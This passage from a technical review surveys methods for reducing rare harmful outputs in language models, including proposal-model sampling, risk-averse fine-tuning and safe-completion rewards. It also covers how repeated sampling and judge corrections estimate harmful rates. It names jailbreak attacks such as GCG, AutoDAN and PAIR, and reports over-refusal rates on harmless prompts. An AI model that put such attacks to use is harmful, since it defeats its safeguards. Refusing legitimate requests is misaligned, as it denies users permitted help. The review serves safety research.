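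In the two-outcome model, the second term widens the gap by an extra $2\alpha(s-m)$, where $s$ is the target's probability of the harmful completion. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and assumes perfect samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues also considered a second kind of target, included in the table, that keeps only completions with rewards below a threshold.

| Training, starting from 10% | $t$ to reach 0.01% | $t$ to reach one in a million |
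|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | 5,002 | about 500,000 |
| With exponential target, $\beta = 10$ | 34 | about 280 |
| With threshold target | 32 | 55 |

Progress with the exponential target slows at very low harmful mass because good completions eventually outweigh harmful ones even in the target. The threshold target has no such limit in this model, but it worked less well in Zhao and colleagues' limited tests. They suspect the proposal model often had nothing to learn from, because a batch may contain no completion below the threshold. The exponential target always gives extra weight to the worst completions available, so it can move the proposal model towards harm in stages.

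An earlier version of the method applied the usual policy gradient to the bad completions, with their own average reward as the baseline. It failed because this raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model soon learned to write them.

### Does it work?

In a first experiment, Zhao and colleagues calculated the probability of bad output exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. An output was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. They added up the probability of bad outputs starting with each possible first token, which took about 50,000 evaluations.

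Standard reinforcement learning quickly cut the probability of bad output and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended at a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. The word list was separate from the classifier that supplied the reward, so this result is better evidence than a lower classifier score would be. The similar reward does not show that the text was good, however. This version of the reward did nothing to preserve fluency, and typical outputs near the end of training included "member member".

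The next two experiments used instruction-following models and 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some designed to elicit harm.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Typical range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Output counted as bad | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Test prompts × completions | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
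| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

The total reward, which Zhao and colleagues call the return, included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Because of this penalty, the model with the highest possible return still produces some bad output if the original did, and reducing that output further must lower the return. In the Llama experiment, where the penalty coefficient was 2, the odds of a completion scoring −7 rather than one scoring 7 would be lower in that model than in the original by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100.

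The researchers trained each method with a range of settings and plotted average return against the rate of bad output. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the comparison methods for Llama, and for SmolLM at the lower rates of bad output. The comparison methods included one that penalized low rewards more steeply and one that sampled from the main model instead of a separate proposal model. Every method had the same total number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the proposal model, so its main model received half as many updates. RePULSe's advantage was larger when the methods had equal numbers of updates.

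They also attacked the trained models, using an automated search to find a ten-token string to append to each of ten prompts. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 completions was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, although with ten prompts each success changes the rate by ten percentage points.

Bad outputs were rare enough in the main tests to make plain sampling noisy. Zhao and colleagues also compared the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, levels they chose to match the reward thresholds. If about 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs were bad, the 50,000 test completions from one run would contain only about five of them. The results are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether every prompt improved.

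### What stands in the way at larger scale

In the SmolLM and Llama experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to train the main model and to decide which outputs were bad, so some of the measured improvement could come from the main model exploiting the reward model's mistakes. After reading samples, they set the thresholds low enough that most outputs below them were plainly bad, but this missed some harmful answers. Low reward also doesn't always mean harm. On ordinary questions, for example, the proposal model tended to write nonsense.

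RePULSe also did best when the main model had little left to gain from further ordinary training. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, RePULSe could beat the other methods when all of them made two passes through the data, but it was far behind those methods when they made four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform them with enough computing power, but have not tested this.

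Targeted sampling is harder with a well-trained model. If the model almost never writes anything harmful, a proposal model copied from it has few bad outputs to learn from at first, so the same shortage of harmful samples limits its training. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a likely difficulty at scale and leave methods for exploring more widely to future work.

A successful proposal model is also dangerous itself, because its purpose is to write the worst outputs the main model might produce. Zhao and colleagues consider the risk small for their weak models, but warn that a capable proposal model could cause serious harm if it were stolen or leaked.

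### Training on the worst outcomes

An older approach keeps ordinary sampling but trains mainly on the worst results. It maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction $a$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r \mid r \text{ is among the worst fraction } a\,\big]$$

Suppose 98 of 100 completions score 1 and two score −10. Their average is 0.78, the same as for a model that always scores 0.78. CVaR reflects the two failures more clearly because it averages only the lowest scores, giving −1.2 for the worst 10% of completions and −10 for the worst 2%.

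In the two-outcome model, CVaR speeds up training, but the harmful mass still falls as $1/t$. Once the harmful mass $m$ is below $a$, the CVaR is $1 - m/a$, so its gradient is $1/a$ times the ordinary one. Training on the worst 10% ($a = 0.1$) reaches a harmful mass of 0.01% at a $t$ of about 500 instead of 5,002, just as a learning rate ten times as high would. CVaR doesn't make harmful completions appear in the samples more often, and when a batch contains none, the "worst" completions are the lowest-scoring safe ones.

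In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to GPT-2 and GPT-J. They began with full batches so that the model would also see good completions, then gradually dropped the highest-scoring ones until only the worst 20% to 40% remained. On the hardest prompts from two datasets, GPT-2's toxicity scores, where higher means less toxic, were 2.06 and 2.83, compared with 1.69 and 2.56 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the task was to continue negative film reviews positively, the score rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the standard deviations across three runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

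These tests mainly concern difficult prompts, the input rarity described in the first section. A batch contains many prompts, so keeping its lowest-scoring completions tends to select the prompts the model handles worst. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to targeting harmful mass by defining the worst fraction of completions separately for each prompt, using a small network to predict the cut-off. Users can choose the fraction when they run the model, so one model replaces several trained for different levels of caution.

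Liu and colleagues compared existing methods, each trained for a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes, on a safety benchmark with Pythia-70M, a very small model. A model trained on the worst 10% of outcomes averaged 8.48 (higher is safer) on the worst 20%, while one trained on the worst 90% averaged 5.57. The first model also scored higher on the worst 80%, at 9.14 against 8.74, so focusing on the tail did not visibly reduce safety there. The adjustable model scored 8.54 on the worst 20%. They note that their evaluation relies mainly on reward models and that there is no accepted rule for choosing the fraction.

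The worst 10% of completions is a much larger group than the worst 0.01%. Training on only the worst 0.01% of completions to a prompt would require 10,000 ordinary samples for each one used. RePULSe's proposal model is meant to avoid drawing so many samples.

### Making the remaining failures less severe

Harmful mass counts a slightly unsafe answer and a detailed set of dangerous instructions equally. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead gives them different rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer's helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

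$$r = h \times s$$

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good score if it explains itself and offers useful alternatives. These illustrative scores show how the reward treats four answers to a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
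| General explanation with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

This gives reinforcement learning something to improve even when every sampled answer is safe, but it doesn't restore the signal on rare harm. In the formula from Mei and colleagues, the push on a dangerous answer is its probability times its shortfall from the average reward. The shortfall is at most 1, so the push on a rare answer stays small. If the model mostly gives bare refusals worth 0.1, the shortfall is only about 0.1. The borderline answer would also score higher than those refusals, so training could make mild violations more common even as it makes severe ones rarer.

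Results from Yuan and colleagues partly fit this. They trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal-based safety training and one with safe-completions, and sampled four answers from each model to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe when those asked for help with wrongdoing. Its unsafe answers were less severe overall.

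Another comparison was between OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the difference.

In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, supported the main result. They rated 33% fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the matched comparison, and 50% fewer for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. They still judged about 10% of answers from each safe-completion model unsafe or borderline unsafe. At that rate, ordinary sampling can find enough failures for training to penalise, so these results provide little evidence about harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

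## Do models trained with penalties give fewer harmful answers than models trained on good examples alone?

In most published comparisons, models trained with a penalty give fewer harmful answers, but the penalty is rarely the only difference between the models. They often learn from answers of different quality, and one may refuse more. In the closest comparison, adding a penalty while keeping the data the same cut harmful answers by about a third under two kinds of attack and by much less under two others.

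Earlier research had pointed to other explanations. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of handling unwanted text during pretraining, including filtering it out, unlikelihood training, and conditional training, which marks text as good or bad so that users can later request the good kind. Conditional training gave the best balance of safety and ability, even though it has no negative gradient. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues found that negative gradients help, but so does training on on-policy data, which means fresh samples from the model itself. A fair test of a penalty therefore has to use the same source of samples with and without it.

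### Adding a penalty to the same data

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Its baseline is the positive-only method of Qi and colleagues, which trains a model to refuse even after the beginning of a harmful answer. The new method, DOOR, keeps that loss and adds an NPO penalty on the harmful answers. The data contain 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, plus 400 ordinary instructions. The researchers generated the harmful answers with a copy of the model whose safeguards they had removed.

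| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Good examples only | With NPO penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a supplied harmful opening | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 21.0% |
| Harmful under GCG, which appends an optimised string | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Harmful under AutoDAN, which disguises requests automatically | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Harmful after a multi-turn conversation | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 52.1% |
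| Refusals on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 45.6% |

Most of the improvement in the first two rows came from the good examples. They cut harmful answers after a harmful opening by 48 percentage points, and the penalty cut them by less than 2 more. The penalty helped more against GCG, where it prevented about 20 further failures in 400 requests, roughly twice the standard error. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the failure rate fell by the same amount, from 15.6% to 10.6%. The results in the multi-turn row differ by only two conversations out of 94, and on Gemma the penalised model did slightly worse on that test.

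Refusals on XSTest barely changed, so the penalised model did not become safer just by refusing everything. However, the refusal rates are hard to interpret because some refusals were probably correct. The paper describes the test prompts as 350 safe queries, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts.

DPO also has a negative gradient, but after a harmful opening it did much worse than positive-only training. It made refusals there even less likely than they were in the original model, which fits the likelihood displacement described earlier. Changing the positive part of DOOR's loss helped about as much as the penalty had. Putting extra weight on the words that turn an answer into a refusal cut the 5.5% to 3.4%, but raised refusals on XSTest to 44.0%.

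In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) compared training on safe answers with penalising harmful answers to the same prompts. They trained base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 1,000 harmful prompts. The positive-only version paired each harmful prompt with a safe answer from a commercial model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two other versions paired it with a harmful answer, which the loss penalised. The first used a likelihood penalty with the same form as unlikelihood. The second used a semantic penalty that moved the model's predictions away from the harmful token in token-embedding space, so that words with similar meanings also lost probability.

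The table adds up their counts of harmful answers to 518 test prompts, for Llama 7B and 13B.

| Harmful prompts in training | Safe answers (7B / 13B) | Likelihood penalty (7B / 13B) | Semantic penalty (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 / 75 | 55 / 74 | 5 / 6 |
| 300 | 50 / 16 | 12 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| 500 | 27 / 9 | 13 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 1,000 | 14 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 |

In every row, models trained with either penalty gave fewer harmful answers than models trained on safe answers alone, although the likelihood penalty's lead on the larger model was only one answer across 100 prompts. The penalties also did not make the models less useful. On AlpacaEval, the 7B model's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 54.5% with the likelihood penalty and 57.4% with the semantic penalty, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on the ordinary instructions alone.

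Two features of the experiment favour the penalties. The harmful training answers came from a fine-tuned version of the model itself, while the safe ones came from another model. Lu and colleagues also used OpenAI's moderation tool both to select the harmful training answers and to label test answers as harmful, so the penalties trained the models to avoid the kind of text the tool would flag.

Penalties made the models equally safe with fewer examples, but they did not reduce over-refusal at a given level of safety. With all three methods, the models refused more harmless prompts as they became safer. Equally safe models refused about as many harmless prompts whether they had learned from refusals or only from penalties on harmful answers. Negative examples were also not enough by themselves, since KTO, a preference method that doesn't need pairs, used the same harmful answers and failed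 to make the models comparably safe.

### Preference losses against supervised training

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, report a much larger gap. They trained four chat models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers with safety labels, and tested them against 20 jailbreak methods, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Between 11.7% and 13.9% of attacks succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 1.8% to 4.0% after DPO, depending on the model.

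But supervised fine-tuning damaged the models in other ways. Their AlpacaEval scores, set at 50% for each untuned model, fell to between 14.8% and 34.9%, compared with 31.7% to 45.9% after DPO. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test fell from 77.6% to 31.8%, while DPO left it at 76.0%. Supervised fine-tuning even raised the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.2-3B from 4.4% to 13.9%.

The collapse in mathematics is more likely due to the quality of the answers than to the lack of a penalty. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they used came from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model than the ones Shen and colleagues trained. Supervised fine-tuning copies such answers, while DPO learns mainly from the difference between the two answers in a pair. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar drop from plain supervised safety training,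 which cut scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.69 to between 0.46 and 0.58.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, on several safety datasets. They measured refusals on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests covering 314 kinds of risk. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 25% to 59% of the requests, depending on the dataset. They also tried a preference loss on one of these datasets. It left this model's refusal rate at 41%, but Qwen3-8B refused 55% of the requests, compared with 43% after supervised fine-tuning.

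In one project, preference training failed where supervised training worked. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make small Portuguese-language models refuse harmful requests. In the second attempt, the model learned to rank the refusal first in nearly every training pair but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

Their training figures suggest why. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average log-probability of the preferred refusals rose by 8.5 nats, while that of the harmful answers fell by only 1.8. A rise of 8.5 nats makes a given refusal about 5,000 times more likely, but a long text can still be extremely unlikely. The loss can therefore improve greatly while the model keeps complying with harmful requests.

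Menezes and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary and helpful answers. The refusal rate on 218 harmful requests rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%, and when they read the six answers not counted as refusals, they found only one real safety failure. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests. These results show that positive examples can work where a preference loss fails despite a nearly perfect training score, but the runs were not matched in data or length of training, so they can't establish that supervised fine-tuning is generally better.

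The mix of data also affected how often the model refused. In an earlier version, ordinary examples made up only 10.6% of the data, and the model refused half of 34 legitimate requests. In a separate experiment that varied only this share, raising it from 10% to 50% cut refusals of legitimate requests from 32.4% to 5.9%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 16 of 16 to 14 of 16. A comparison between a penalty and a supervised baseline could therefore give a different result with another mix.

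Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. Every version refused all 500 harmful test prompts, including the untuned model, which wrote Hausa too poorly to give harmful help, so the safety score could not distinguish between them. With the larger dataset, DPO after supervised training cut refusals of 200 harmless prompts from 24.5% to 11.0%, but the language quality of the model's answers to harmful prompts fell from 0.350 to 0.036 on a scale of 0 to 1. The resulting model was close to the untuned one on most measures, so DPO may mainly have undone the supervised training.

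### Reinforcement learning and fresh samples

Reinforcement learning changes the loss and also has the model learn from its own current answers. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with and without written reasoning, using the same prompts and similar computing power. The supervised and DPO models learned from fixed answers by DeepSeek-R1. For each method, they varied the share of harmful prompts in the training set from 10% to 90% to compare safety at similar levels of refusal.

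The test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, under four kinds of attack. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless XSTest prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, so neither reasoning nor extra refusals can explain the whole advantage. But under GCG, one of the attacks, the supervised model with reasoning was safer than the reinforcement-learning model without it.

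Kim and colleagues compared models for which half of the training prompts were harmful. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, 27.0% of the supervised model's answers were harmful, compared with 5.6% after reinforcement learning with reasoning. These figures cover only answers in which the model finished its reasoning, which were at least 94% of answers for both models.

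The supervised and DPO models hardly became safer when the share of harmful prompts rose. DPO has a negative gradient, so this suggests that fresh samples and a reward mattered more than the penalty. The supervised model may also have learned unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1, which a safety reward would have discouraged. When the researchers used only harmful prompts for reinforcement learning, the model stopped reasoning and refused harmless requests too, so they added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

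Jia and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same prompts and found smaller differences. Reinforcement learning raised the AIR-Bench refusal rate from 59% to 66% for the DeepSeek-based model and from 51% to 58% for Qwen3-8B. Scores on a separate safety test rose by only 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Because AIR-Bench counts refusals, part of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind. The effect on other abilities was mixed. On graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek-based model scored 49.7% with reinforcement learning and 47.5% with supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B scored 58.3% and 59.8%.

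Fresh samples do not guarantee a large improvement either. When Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, 4.0% to 12.2% of attacks succeeded, which was worse than DPO on all four models. Their method, SIRL, reduced this to between 0.0% and 1.3% by rewarding answers whose tokens the model predicted with confidence. The model tends to be more confident in refusals than in harmful answers, so this reward favours refusals without a judge. Both methods use fresh samples and make answers with below-average rewards less likely, so much of the difference probably comes from the reward. SIRL kept AlpacaEval scores between 47.7% and 51.9%, but late in training the model began to refuse some harmless questions.

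### The results side by side

The table gives one comparison from each study, with the positive-only result first in the last two columns. "Harmful" means an answer that the study's judge counted as a failure. In the rows for Jia and Menezes, this includes every answer that was not a refusal.

| Study | Model and training data | Test and judge | Harmful: good examples only / with penalty | Side effects, same order |
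|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; 400 harmful requests, with or without NPO | 400 requests under GCG; model judge | 14.3% / 9.3% | XSTest refusals 39.6% / 40.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 7B; 1,000 harmful prompts, safe answers or likelihood penalty | 518 prompts; moderation tool | 2.7% / 0% | Same over-refusal curve |
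| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; PKU-SafeRLHF, supervised or DPO | 20 attacks; rules and model judge | 11.7% / 1.8% | AlpacaEval 19.1% / 31.7% |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; 10,000 Hausa examples, supervised or with DPO added | 500 prompts; Gemini | 0% / 0% | Harmless prompts refused 24.5% / 11.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct; 2,000 prompts, supervised or reinforcement learning | 400 requests under PAIR; Llama-13B classifier | 27.0% / 5.6% | Better trade-off with XSTest for reinforcement learning |
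| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; STAR-1 prompts, supervised or reinforcement learning | AIR-Bench; GPT-4o | 41% / 34% | Science questions 47.5% / 49.7% |
| Menezes and colleagues | 1.7-billion-parameter Manacá models; supervised or DPO, different data | 218 and 16 requests; search for refusal wording | 2.8% / 100% | 9.2% of legitimate requests refused / not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, supervised; Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO; different data | 520 requests, three training runs; model judge | 10.5% / 0.06% | Harmful after further harmless training 70.1% / 75.4% |

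Only the first row adds a penalty and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The last two rows compare models trained on different data, and the others change the source of the answers, the kind of loss or both. The published counts generally score one answer per prompt. Such tests measure how often a model fails across many prompts or attacks, but they give little information about the probability of a harmful answer to any one prompt. A model with a 1% chance of answering a prompt harmfully would pass a single-answer test on that prompt 99% of the time.

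### Harmful rates below 0.1%

No published study appears to have measured harmful mass below 0.1% in matched models trained with and without a penalty. The lowest nonzero figure in the table, 0.06%, is Zhang and colleagues' average over three training runs with 520 requests each. That average and its standard deviation of 0.11 match a single harmful answer in 1,560. With preference pairs chosen to sound more natural, the rate was 0.19% in every run, or three harmful answers in 1,560. They did not train the same model on the preferred answers alone.

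The near-perfect results for SIRL have a similar weakness. The test uses JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, so 20 attacks give about 2,000 answers per model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.1% in one place and 0.4% in another. This gap of 0.3 percentage points is larger than any possible difference between two rates below 0.1%.

A very low rate of harmful answers right after training may not last. Zhang and colleagues continued training their models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The DPO model that had given one harmful answer in 1,560 then gave harmful answers to 75.4% of requests. Their best supervised Mistral model, trained on safe answers that explained what was wrong with each request, went from 10.5% to 70.1%. A version trained on fixed refusal sentences went from 23.9% to 86.5%, so the wording of good examples affected safety both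 before and after the extra training.

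## How much harmful mass does repeated sampling find in safety-trained models?

When researchers sample thousands of answers to the same harmful request, they usually find harm that a single answer would have missed. One test sampled 10,000 answers per request from each of five safety-trained models. Depending on the model, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests received at least one apparently harmful answer. The developers had trained these models with penalties as well as good examples, so the results do not show how much harm would remain after positive-only fine-tuning. The judge may also have mistaken some harmless answers for harmful ones.

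### What plain sampling can resolve

Plain sampling estimates the harmful mass $p$ by generating $n$ completions to a prompt and dividing the number of harmful ones by $n$. The chance of seeing no harmful completion is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A tester who finds no harm in 10,000 samples can therefore be 95% confident that the harmful mass is below 0.03%. The table gives the chance of finding at least one harmful completion.

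| Harmful mass | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If some completions are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact 95% interval for the harmful mass. Its upper end is the mass at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the mass at which a count this high or higher would be equally rare. For 10 harmful completions in 10,000, the estimate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use the same example, but a misprint puts their upper end at 0.018%, which is below the estimate. For one harmful completion in 10,000, the interval is much wider relative to the estimate, running from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a factor of about 220.

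The typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of harmful completions. With 10 expected, the error is about 32%. Reducing it to 10% requires 100 expected harmful completions, which takes a million samples if the harmful mass is 0.01% and 100 million if it is one in a million.

Testing many prompts weakens the guarantee, because each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that the bounds for 313 prompts all hold, a tester has to reduce the allowed chance of error for each bound to 5%/313. If none of a prompt's $n$ sampled completions is harmful, its bound is then about $8.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, or 0.087% with 10,000 samples.

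### When most flagged answers are harmless

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse the effect of errors for a system at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. Let $r$ be the share of harmful items that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. If the true harmful mass is $m$, the share of all items flagged is

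$$m_{\text{flagged}} = r\,m + f\,(1-m)$$

If the harmful mass is 0.01% and the judge catches 90% of harmful completions with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then 10 of every 100,000 completions are harmful, and the judge flags 9 of them along with about 100 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged completions are harmful, and the measured rate, 0.109%, is about eleven times the true one. Taking more samples would reduce the random error but not this bias. Even if training removed all the harm, the judge would still flag 0.1% of completions.

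Dobi and colleagues tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, because these can make the measured rate many times too high when harm is rare. Missing 10% of the harmful items lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human check of the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also use. The researchers attacked four models with harmful requests, kept only answers that the judge scored above 0.5, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful. But it also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from the least to the most harmful rating, which is possible only if the counts are right.

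That 22% does not apply directly to ordinary requests. Several of the attacks produce distorted text that is hard for judges to classify. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

The paper's headline finding is that four other judges did little better than chance, but they were tested only on answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Still, a measurement of rare harm depends on the flagged answers. Adding judges did not solve the problem, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

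### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The standard correction solves the equation above for $m$:

$$m = \frac{m_{\text{flagged}} - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating the judge's two error rates from a calibration set with known labels. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is the true harmful mass.

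Estimating $f$ precisely enough is difficult. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10. The estimate of $f$ is then 0.1% with a standard error of 0.032%, three times the harmful mass being measured. Reducing that standard error to a tenth of the harmful mass would take about 10 million checked answers. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about $f$ dominates when violations are rare, so they plan their human checks around the number of harmless items.

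If the estimate of $f$ is slightly too high, the corrected harmful mass can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to find similar comments in peer reviews, sets negative results to zero. Its judge had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any flagged rate below that became zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when $r$ and $f$ are close, because it then divides by a number near zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −0.146 to 0.197, so the correction could not show which condition had the higher rate.

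Even a precise calibration fails if the judge makes more mistakes on the new answers than on the calibration set. This can easily happen when a tester compares two versions of a model. If one version refuses briefly and the other adds safe advice on the same subject, the judge may wrongly flag the second more often.

Having people read every flagged answer is often simpler when harm is rare. In the example, they would read 109 answers instead of labelling millions, and they would remove the false positives without estimating $f$. The share of flagged answers they confirm as harmful applies only to the model being tested, because it depends on the harmful mass. With the same judge, 8% of flagged answers are harmful when the harmful mass is 0.01%, and 90% are harmful when it is 1%.

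Reading only the flagged answers leaves out any harm that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a judged failure rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. If a tester knew that a judge caught 20% of harmful answers, zero flags in 10,000 samples would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the harmful rate, instead of 0.03%.

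### Testing the distribution instead of one answer

Many safety tests examine only one greedily decoded answer per request. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed sampling many answers and reporting an upper bound on the probability of a bad one. The experiments generally used 1,024 samples and 99% confidence. With these settings, the bound is 0.45% if none of the sampled answers is bad.

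One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the chance of revealing the correct answer was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Sampling uncertainty cannot explain bounds that high, because with 1,024 samples a bound above 10% requires about 80 correct answers.

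Scholten and colleagues then gave Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For all three models, sampled answers were clearly more toxic on average than the greedy answer. The models generally looked robust when judged by their greedy answers, but the researchers concluded from the samples that none of them was robust.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

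Angell and colleagues took more samples from newer models. They gave five models 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests without jailbreaks and generated 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Lowest average harmful mass that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.053% |
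| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 0.013% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 0.010% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 0.003% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0.002% |

The third column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000. The last column estimates the harmful mass from this share by assuming that every request has the same harmful mass. For Olmo-3-7B, a harmful mass of 0.002% gives each request a 17.9% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000. If the harmful mass varies between requests, the average must be higher to produce the same share, so the last column is a low estimate. The true average could be much higher, because a few requests that the model nearly always answers harmfully would raise the average a lot but barely change the third column.

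Which of two models looks safer can therefore depend on the number of samples. Suppose that for a tenth of requests, model A gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and for the rest it never does, while model B gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time for every request.

| Samples per request | A: requests with a harmful answer | B: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 1% |
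| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
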